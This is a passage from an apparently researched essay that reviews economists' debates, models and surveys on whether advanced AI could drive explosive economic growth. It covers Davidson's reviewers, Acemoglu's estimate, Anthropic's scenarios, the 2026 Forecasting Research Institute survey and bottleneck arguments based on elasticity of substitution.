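In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones praised the study as balanced and clear but considered 30 percent growth "very unlikely", though he declined to give a number. He offered several arguments for this view.

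Jones first questioned Davidson's argument that because growth had once risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, it could conceivably do so again and reach 30 percent. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends on the starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. On his reading, history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and might rise tenfold again. The other objects that history only supports adding another 0.3 points, and that 3 percent growth would be crazy. The first economist would have been right. Davidson accepted that this doesn't make 30 percent likely, and became less inclined to rely on the ratio, but he thought the example was a fair answer to anyone who would rule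 out such growth because it sounds absurd.

Jones also illustrated the scale of 30 percent annual growth, which would make people about 700 times richer after 25 years (he rounded this to 1,000). American incomes today are about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so those 25 years would have to bring several times more progress than all of history. Davidson answered that much of history's progress went into feeding more people instead of making each one richer, and that ten years of 30 percent growth would be closer to repeating the past century. Jones partly agreed, finding a decade of 30 percent growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which would multiply incomes 250 billion times over a century.

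Jones's main objection was bottlenecks. He gave the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Corn became cheap, and farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so further gains there hardly affect overall growth. Jones thought AI would do the same to whatever it did well. Self-driving cars, for instance, would save the cost of a driver, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

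He supported this with a calculation. If AI did half of the economy's tasks and became infinitely productive at them, he wrote, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson's calculation, with an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, gave a fourfold rise. In the standard formula, when AI becomes infinitely productive at a fraction f of tasks and workers stay where they are, output rises by a factor of

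(1 / (1 − f))^(σ/(1−σ))

With f at one half and σ at two thirds, this equals 4, as Davidson said. A rise of 50 percent requires σ to be about 0.37. So the two disagreed about how easily tasks substitute for one another, which economists can try to measure. Speed matters too, as in GATE. A fourfold rise over five years means growth of about 30 percent a year, but over 50 years it means less than 3 percent a year.

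Davidson also suggested that AI could produce high growth more easily by raising everyone to the living standards of people who are already rich. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million a year. Raising the average to $1 million in 18 years would mean growth of about 30 percent a year, without anyone having to invent new things to consume. Jones replied that most countries are poor because of corruption, conflict and weak institutions, and that he had seen no argument that AI would fix those. He added that doctors, lawyers and public employees would resist being replaced. Davidson thought this resistance could delay automation for a long time but not block it permanently, because any region that allowed full automation would grow faster than the rest.

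Other reviewers' views varied more widely. The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth at "Like 0% low" and supported his estimate with an argument about demand. If productivity doubles every year in one product and stays flat in another, spending shifts towards the second, and overall growth falls towards zero.

Paul Gaggl answered the prospect of growth above 30 percent with "why not?" Gaggl found it plausible that AI could take over the production of ideas completely, which would surely raise growth above 2 percent, and saw no reason to rule out a much higher figure. But Gaggl questioned how long such growth could last. At 30 percent a year, an average world income of about $23,000 would reach $4 billion within 46 years, roughly the annual gain in Bill Gates's fortune at the time of the review. Gaggl wondered what people would want after that.

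Davidson later accepted that two of the reviewers gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did, but objected when a critic presented their reviews as simply negative. Jones's later comments support that objection. In an interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, he said that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth", though he still doubted the 30 percent figure. Much of his scepticism is therefore about whether machines will ever do everything, and less about what would happen if they did.

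### Clancy and Besiroglu

In 2023 Asterisk published a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, whose paper with Erdil appeared later that year. They assumed that AI could do most or all human tasks and debated whether growth would then increase tenfold for at least a decade, Besiroglu's strict definition of explosive growth. Besiroglu put the probability at 65 percent. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability at the low end of the explosive range.

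Both figures are conditional on such AI being developed. Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80 percent likely to arrive this century, which gives an overall probability of 52 percent. Clancy's estimate is more revealing because it can't reflect doubt that the technology will exist.

Clancy used a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In his example, invention requires many tasks, each of which gets 1 percent harder every year, and machines take over 1 percent of the tasks every year. This frees just enough workers to offset the growing difficulty, so growth stays at 2 percent. He considered this a fair description of the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators without visibly changing the growth rate.

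Besiroglu accepted the model but expected automation to be much faster. Earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, whereas one AI system might automate many tasks at once. Besiroglu reckoned that output could rise ten to a hundred times even if AI could not do a quarter of tasks. Sceptics would therefore have to show that automation would take about a century, since a tenfold rise means growth of 26 percent a year over a decade but only 2.3 percent a year over a century.

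Clancy answered that automation would be slow, held back by "a billion little bottlenecks". These included missing training data, the time that crops and clinical trials take, licensing laws, customers who prefer dealing with people, and contests such as advertising, in which better AI on both sides achieves nothing. He did not think any one of these would be enough on its own. Besiroglu replied to several, arguing for example that researchers could run many experiments at once instead of one after another, but Clancy found most of these replies speculative.

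Like Davidson, he doubted that models of ordinary growth would be reliable so far outside past experience. In a 2026 essay, he returned to the question of how far to trust such arguments. Besiroglu ended by calling anything between 25 and 75 percent a reasonable balance of the evidence, so Clancy's upper figure was only five points outside that range.

The AI world and the economics profession overlapped in this debate, and much of the early engagement happened because Open Philanthropy, a funder that was worried about AI, asked for it. The foundation employed Davidson and Clancy, the latter as a research fellow, and recruited Benjamin Jones as a reviewer. It also funded Epoch AI, whose associate director, Besiroglu, worked at MIT. The foundation deserves credit for paying people who disagreed with one another.

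### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the figure people most often set against forecasts of explosive growth. Potlogea and Ho, for example, open their article by contrasting it with growth of 30 percent a year. The comparison is misleading because Acemoglu estimated how AI would affect existing tasks over ten years.

His method multiplies four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from a research centre that Acemoglu co-directs, sets them beside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year:

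| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would profit from automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will take on 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years (0.20 × 0.23) and cut the total cost of each of those tasks by 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.66 percent over the decade.

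Aghion and Bunel don't dispute any of the theory, but their estimate is ten times as large as Acemoglu's because they use larger values for all four inputs. The first is three times as large, the second 2.2 times, the third 1.5 times and the fourth slightly larger, and these differences multiply. Two of the inputs are guesses about how capable AI will be and how quickly firms will adopt it, so the estimate is only as reliable as those guesses.

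No choice of inputs can make this formula produce explosive growth. If AI could affect every task, firms automated all of them, and the machines cost nothing, the first three numbers would all be 100 percent. With Aghion and Bunel's figure for labour's share, TFP would then rise by 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year over ten years. The increase is limited because the formula adds up savings on the work people do now, and those savings can't exceed what the economy spends on labour.

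The calculation also leaves out what drives growth in the explosive models, where higher output pays for more machines and the machines do research. In the calculation, AI raises the level of productivity once, and growth then returns to its old rate. This approach relies on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate when changes are small. The theorem is a sensible tool for AI that touches a twentieth of the economy, but it would be badly wrong if machines could do everything.

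Acemoglu's estimate belongs with the work that does not consider explosive growth, so it would be unfair to call it a dismissal or to cite it as proof that explosive growth won't happen.

By August 2026 Acemoglu had become more impressed by the technology, but he had not published a new growth figure. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports him saying that only someone with their head in the sand could still regard AI as a machine for producing plausible noise. He praised its work in coding and mathematical proofs but said it needed a lot of "detailed babysitting". He also said that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed. In terms of his own formula, he seemed more doubtful about the share of tasks that firms would automate than about what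 AI could do.

### The Anthropic scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which place Acemoglu's estimate and the prospect of explosive growth in a single model. Two of the economists, Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, had been following the subject for years, and both commented on Davidson's study before it came out in 2021.

Their three scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do by 2030 and how widely people use it:

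| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
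| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 15.4 percent is 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, which would be enough for MacAskill's side to win its bet.

The model's productivity gain is close to what Acemoglu's formula gives. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work (0.5 × 0.6), the logarithmic gain on that work is 0.8, and labour earns 60 percent of income. Multiplying the three gives a TFP gain of about 14 percent, close to the model's exact result of 13.4. GDP rises by more than twice as much because higher returns attract investment, leaving the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The GDP gain depends on how readily savers supply capital. It is 21 percent if the supply is less responsive and 43 percent if the supply is unlimited at the current rate of return.

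Growth can reach 15 percent in this model because so much of the change happens at once. AI spreads along an S-shaped curve in all three scenarios, and in the extreme one 2030 falls on the steep part. But the model confines AI to office and professional work, which makes up 62 percent of employment, and AI is already doing almost half of that work by 2030. After that, the rest of the economy would increasingly hold growth back unless robots took over physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out that possibility, and largely for that reason they stop at 2030. The 15 percent is a growth rate during a transition, and the model gives no grounds for extending it through the following decade.

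Research adds very little even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is partly because research still needs physical work and partly because new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues also omit some of the feedback between research and automation, so the model can't produce a singularity. They regard their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-developed the 2026 model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough to make growth accelerate. The two models can make opposite assumptions about feedback because neither is a forecast.

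Charles Jones has engaged with the forecasts, but he and Tonetti still expect bottlenecks to restrain growth. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three scenarios, though they say none can be ruled out today. An economist can therefore work out what 15 percent growth would involve while thinking it very unlikely.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects. It says its Economics team built the model and used Claude as a research and writing assistant. The company sent a draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu, Benjamin Jones, Moll and Tonetti, without asking them to endorse the conclusions. Some of them thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological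 progress.

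## What surveys of economists show

Davidson's reviewers and the economists who read Anthropic's draft were a small group, and most had already thought about AI. Surveys reach more of the profession, but most have collected only unconditional forecasts, which can't show why an economist expects ordinary growth.

Suppose one economist gives a 1 percent chance to AI that can do all human work, and expects 30 percent growth if it arrives. Another gives it a 50 percent chance and expects 2.6 percent growth if it arrives. If both expect 2 percent growth without it, each one's average forecast is about 2.3 percent. Only forecasts conditional on the AI arriving would show that the first economist accepts the argument that it would cause explosive growth, despite doubting it will arrive, and that the second rejects that argument.

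Medians are even less informative than averages about the chance of extreme growth. Someone who gave explosive growth a 20 percent chance could still report a median growth forecast only slightly above 2 percent, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest outcomes are.

### Polls without a stated level of AI

Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts on economic growth to forecast world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018) reports a median forecast of about 2.1 percent growth a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A decade of 30 percent annual growth would raise the 90-year average to almost 5 percent, about two and a half standard deviations above that median. The forecasts therefore imply a very low probability of explosive growth, but they don't show whether the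 experts had considered AI or simply extended past trends.

In late 2025, the Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent American and European economists, asked its panels whether adopting AI would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" over ten years. According to the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 46 percent of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed, after weighting by confidence. The European results were similar, at 44, 50 and 6 percent.

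These answers are compatible with almost any view of explosive growth. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a substantial effect as one large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed with the statement, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Acemoglu disagreed, saying that useful applications "aren't around yet" and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

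In an earlier poll, from about 2023, the Clark Center asked economists whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise growth over the following two decades. Eric Maskin expected a very substantial increase eventually, though perhaps not within ten years. Richard Thaler asked why AI should "move the needle" when the internet and smartphones had not. They may have disagreed about how AI affects an economy or had quite different kinds of AI in mind.

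### The 2026 survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both kinds of forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey they ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, led the project, and Open Philanthropy funded it. Two co-authors, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, also work on models of explosive growth.

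The team invited economists who work on AI or on growth and technology, as well as well-known economists, including Nobel laureates and the Clark Center's American panel. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and most of them finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

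Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work on the survey, which took eight hours on average. They could also win $500 prizes for the best explanations, but neither payment depended on accuracy.

The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those on the invitation lists. Only 26 percent had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57 percent of those on the lists. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from under-represented continents and experience levels, which lowered the growth forecasts somewhat.

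Everyone then considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Office work and research | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance coding jobs that take a person five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can |
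| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive tasks and can compress years of research into months or days | Robots can work in any home or factory |

The scenarios counted a capability only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. They did not specify how quickly firms would adopt these capabilities, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

### How much growth they expected

The growth rates below are annual averages for US GDP over five years, 2025–29 for the 2030 forecasts and 2045–49 for the 2050 forecasts.

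| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the rapid scenario | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Median growth by 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Median growth by 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Median growth by 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Median growth by 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
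| 80% interval for 2050, rapid scenario | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Probability of growth above 10% by 2050, rapid scenario | 5.0% | 10.4% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Probability of growth above 10% by 2050, unconditional | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The economists expected AI to help growth. Their unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5 percent, while eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. But when they assumed rapid AI progress, their median forecast for 2050 rose by only one percentage point. The last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than 3.5 percent was 1992–2001.

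No group's median forecast was near explosive growth, which makes it harder to explain the doubt as peculiar to economists. But the AI experts were more divided. In the rapid scenario, at least a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for 2050, while three quarters of the economists gave one of 4.5 percent or less.

To estimate the chance of growth above 10 percent, Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's low, central and high forecasts, then combined the curves within each group. They capped the results at 10 percent to keep a few very high forecasts from dominating the measured spread. The published charts therefore show how much probability lies above 10 percent, but not how it is distributed above that level. By this method, the economists as a group gave at most a 5 percent chance to average growth of 15, 20 or 30 percent, even in the rapid scenario.

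Most of that 5 percent must come from a minority of the economists, because a bell curve fitted to the whole group's median answers (1.0, 3.5 and 7.0 percent) gives only about a 0.4 percent chance of growth above 10 percent. A bell curve may understate this chance, since it is symmetrical and the median answers extend further above the central forecast than below it.

The small differences between the economists' median growth forecasts would make the economy about 40 percent larger in 2050 under rapid AI than under slow AI, if growth changes steadily between the two periods. That is close to the 50 percent gain Benjamin Jones expected if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Someone who believed in strong bottlenecks might therefore give the median answer, but so might someone who expected weaker bottlenecks and very slow adoption.

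### The reasons they gave

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others cited ageing populations, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

The economists' other forecasts suggest they expected slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most work better than people by 2030, but the median economist expected people to use generative AI in only 24 percent of their working hours that year, rising to 62 percent by 2050. These figures exclude work that AI does entirely by itself. They expected labour's share of income to fall from about 55 to 45 percent over 25 years. They seem to have imagined a much more gradual transition than the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled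 for Anthropic, in which labour loses 15 points in about six years.

Some economists expected rapid AI to reduce growth in other ways. Many people might leave the workforce, or there might be unrest or war. One wrote that humanity could lose control of AI, destroying most of civilisation and bringing growth to zero. An economist can therefore take very powerful AI seriously and still forecast low growth.

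Respondents also gave reasons other than bottlenecks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. This base-rate argument would apply to any cause of fast growth. Superforecasters relied on historical trends more than on anything else.

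Respondents whose unconditional growth forecasts were in the top fifth of all responses tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in a world that had changed so much, and wondered whether it would include economic activity in space.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

In 2025, Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists and AI researchers would make similar growth forecasts if they expected similar AI.

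Cunningham's compendium lists 14 studies from 2023 to 2025, with the annual growth each attributes to AI. Twelve of the estimates range from 0.07 to 2.8 percentage points. The other two, from Korinek and Suh's scenarios and Epoch AI's GATE, are 18 and 30 percent, and both come from models in which AI eventually automates all work. The low estimates are not fully independent, because Acemoglu's, one from the International Monetary Fund and one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model all assume that firms will profit from automating 23 percent of the tasks AI could affect.

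Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion by measuring what made their respondents' forecasts differ. Their method is like drawing growth rates at random, each time choosing a scenario, then an economist, then a value from the range that economist considered possible in that scenario. They divided the total variance of the results, a standard measure of spread, among four sources. For this calculation, they merged the slow and moderate scenarios.

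| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement linked to how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Where they do disagree, their differing views on how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI capability account for about 50 times as much of the disagreement as their differing views on how capable AI will be.

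The method could have shown that disagreement about AI progress mattered more than disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters who largely agree about growth in each scenario but put the chance of rapid AI progress at 40 and 10 percent. For that pair, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11 percent of the spread, and disagreement about its effects accounts for 3 percent.

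The surveyed economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress was, but this made little difference to their growth forecasts. The middle half put the probability of the rapid scenario between 6.7 and 20 percent. They typically expected that scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so moving from one end of the range to the other changes the average forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Their forecasts of growth under the rapid scenario varied more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

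The 50-to-1 ratio exaggerates how much economists disagree about powerful AI. About 10.5 of the 16.1 points come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may disagree about immigration or trade rather than AI. The rapid scenario contributes the other 5.6 points, still almost 20 times the share linked to expected capabilities.

Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have pictured AI that barely qualified and another something far more capable. Karger and colleagues think such differences were small, because most respondents who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The problem is worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios specify what AI can do only for 2030. Two economists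 could agree about the economics and still give different forecasts for 2050 because they expected AI to have different capabilities in 2045.

Cunningham's explanation accounts for the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and that of Epoch AI's GATE model better than it accounts for the survey results. Acemoglu and Epoch AI modelled very different technologies. The surveyed economists considered the same description of rapid AI progress, and most still forecast growth within the historical range.

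Even so, some of those who spent eight hours on the survey may have agreed to suppose the rapid scenario without thinking through its consequences. This suggestion is based on only one economist's experience. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay about artificial general intelligence, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham now thinks that this might happen, and that things "would go bananas" if it did.

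### How far to trust the survey

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147, or about 3 percent, completed the survey. People who agree to spend a working day forecasting the effects of AI are probably more interested in it than their peers. It is unclear whether that makes them more or less sceptical, and weighting the responses by experience and continent can't correct for this difference in interest.

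Only two of the 69 economists came from the well-known group, which made up about a ninth of the invitation lists, so the results are weak evidence of what the profession's most prominent members think. The Clark Center polls reach many of those people, but their question is too vague to show what they expect. The sample is large enough to show that its own median is far below explosive growth. The statistical margin of error runs from 3.0 to 4.0 percent for the economists' 3.5 percent, and from 3.5 to 7.0 percent for the AI experts' 5.3 percent.

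The rapid scenario also does not include the full automation that many explosive-growth models assume. AI surpasses people at most tasks, but the remaining tasks could limit growth. An economist could therefore forecast 3.5 percent growth in this scenario and 30 percent if machines did everything. This explains only part of the gap between the economists' forecasts and the models' results, because growth in GATE becomes explosive well before AI can do every task. In an earlier survey that Karger and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task. The year 2047 is in the middle of the later forecast period, for which the economists' unconditional median forecast was 2.5 percent growth.

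The survey could also miss a period of explosive growth. Its questions covered 2025–29 and 2045–49, so a few years of 20 percent growth in the late 2030s would fall between them. A single year above 15 percent, enough to settle MacAskill's bet, might not raise a five-year average above 10 percent. The survey's web pages also prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have encouraged cautious answers. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on these rates too much.

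AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is close to the coding ability that the slow scenario describes for 2030. Economists would probably now consider faster progress more likely.

A newer survey suggests that economists would change their growth forecasts only slightly if they came to see rapid AI progress as more likely. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the main survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answers questions every month. The panel's 54 economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent, twice the figure in the main survey. Their median growth forecast for that scenario was 3.0 percent by 2030, slightly lower than in the main survey, and 4.0 percent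 by 2050, half a percentage point higher. The panel's AI experts expected 6.0 percent by 2050, and its computer scientists expected 5.5 percent.

The two samples differ in more than their dates, so the higher probability may not mean that economists changed their minds during the winter. Both sets of answers imply that a typical economist who became certain of rapid AI progress would still expect growth of only about 4 percent.

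## The bottleneck argument and its critics

An economist who expects only 4 percent growth from AI that outperforms people at most tasks may believe that the remaining tasks would hold back the whole economy. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the economy's work AI takes over, how quickly it does so, and how well doing more of that work can make up for a shortage of everything else.

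### Why cheap tasks lose importance

An economist's desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet economists are not 100 million times as productive. As Charles Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links. The idea owes much to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's other parts could not compensate for one bad seal, however well they worked.

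The elasticity of substitution between two tasks, written σ, measures how strongly their relative use responds to their relative price. Suppose one task becomes 100 times cheaper relative to another. If σ is 0.5, firms use ten times as much of it relative to the other task, so relative spending on it falls to a tenth. If σ is 1, they use 100 times as much and relative spending stays the same. If σ is above 1, relative spending on it rises.

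An elasticity below 1 produces Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players as it did 200 years ago, but their pay has had to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so live music has become expensive compared with manufactured goods. As one sector's output becomes cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to what remains expensive. This slows overall growth, because each sector's growth is weighted by its share of spending. If one sector grows by 20 percent a year and another by 1 percent, the economy grows by 10.5 percent when spending is evenly divided, but by only 2.9 percent when the fast sector receives a tenth of spending.

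*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds this pattern in computers. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. But the share fell much less than a low elasticity of substitution alone would imply. If computing became 100 times cheaper and computers kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would cut relative spending on them by 96 percent. Either the elasticity is closer to 1, or computers kept taking over new tasks, as machines generally do in the paper's model.

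### The ceiling on output

The standard way to express this is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With two groups of tasks, it is

Y = [a X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + b X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, X₁ is the amount of work done on tasks that AI can take over, X₂ is the amount done on all other tasks, and a and b are weights. If Y, X₁ and X₂ all start at 1, the weights equal the two groups' initial shares of costs, s and 1 − s. When σ is 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets equal −1 and the function becomes

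Y = 1 / (s/X₁ + (1 − s)/X₂)

Suppose AI can take over tasks that account for half of all costs. If it does ten times as much of that work, output rises by a factor of 1.82. A hundred times as much gives 1.98. If the work becomes free and unlimited, the first term vanishes and output reaches its ceiling:

Y = 1 / (1 − s)

The ceiling is twice the original output for a share of one half, and ten times for a share of nine tenths. The growth that this adds depends on how long the change takes:

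| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplied by | Annual growth over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 14.9% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Three quarters | 4 | 32% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 58% | 16.6% | 4.7% |

An economist who expects AI to take over 90 percent of the economy in 50 years will forecast the same growth rate as one who expects it to take over half in 15 years. The last tasks also matter most, because extending automation from 90 to 95 percent of costs doubles output again, just as automating the first 50 percent did.

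The 13 percent threshold of Davidson and colleagues assumes an elasticity of 1, at which output has no ceiling. The function becomes Y = X₁^s X₂^(1−s), and a millionfold increase in half of the work raises output a thousandfold. But the gain is much smaller when the share is small. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so a million times as much software would raise output by only 32 percent.

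Below 1, the ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. The general formula, which also separated Davidson from Benjamin Jones, raises 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ):

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (office and other cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
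| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 in their March 2026 draft and attribute a third of GDP to cognitive labour. Free and unlimited cognitive work would then make the economy less than a fifth larger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's article by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives a 19 percent gain from replacing half of all inputs. The formula produces that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

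These ceilings assume that workers produce nothing else once AI takes over their work. If half of all workers lost cognitive jobs and were equally good at the remaining human work, the labour available for that work would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's gain of just under a fifth would then become about 48 percent. In an economy where labour was the only cost, moving everyone to the remaining tasks would square the gains in the elasticity-0.5 column. The twofold gain for one half would become fourfold, and the tenfold gain for nine tenths would become a hundredfold.

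*AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives a ceiling from Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers with several processors. If a quarter of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can be done at most four times as fast. This ceiling has the same form, 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the work that can be sped up, but it applies even when tasks can't substitute for one another, because the time saved goes into the remaining work. A low elasticity of substitution therefore limits the gains less when people can change what they do. If programmers can't become nurses or electricians, the economy would stay closer to the lower ceilings.

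### Jones and Tonetti's evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti asked how strongly these bottlenecks had affected past growth. Their model has a fixed set of essential tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to machines when they cost the same as people, so it gains only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people.

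To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

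Combined with data on productivity and incomes, these rates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later TFP growth, even if machines had improved as quickly as they did. This explains how such rapid progress in machines could coexist with 2 percent growth. The tasks machines already did mattered less and less as machines got better at them, so growth depended on machines also taking over new tasks.

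However, the estimates are fragile. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change.

The elasticity is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and recent papers that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits, because some of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. Nordhaus had found a capital-labour elasticity close to 1. These differences greatly affect the predicted gain in output. If the inputs that account for nine tenths of costs became free, output would rise 2.7-fold at an elasticity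 of 0.3, but 32-fold at 0.6.

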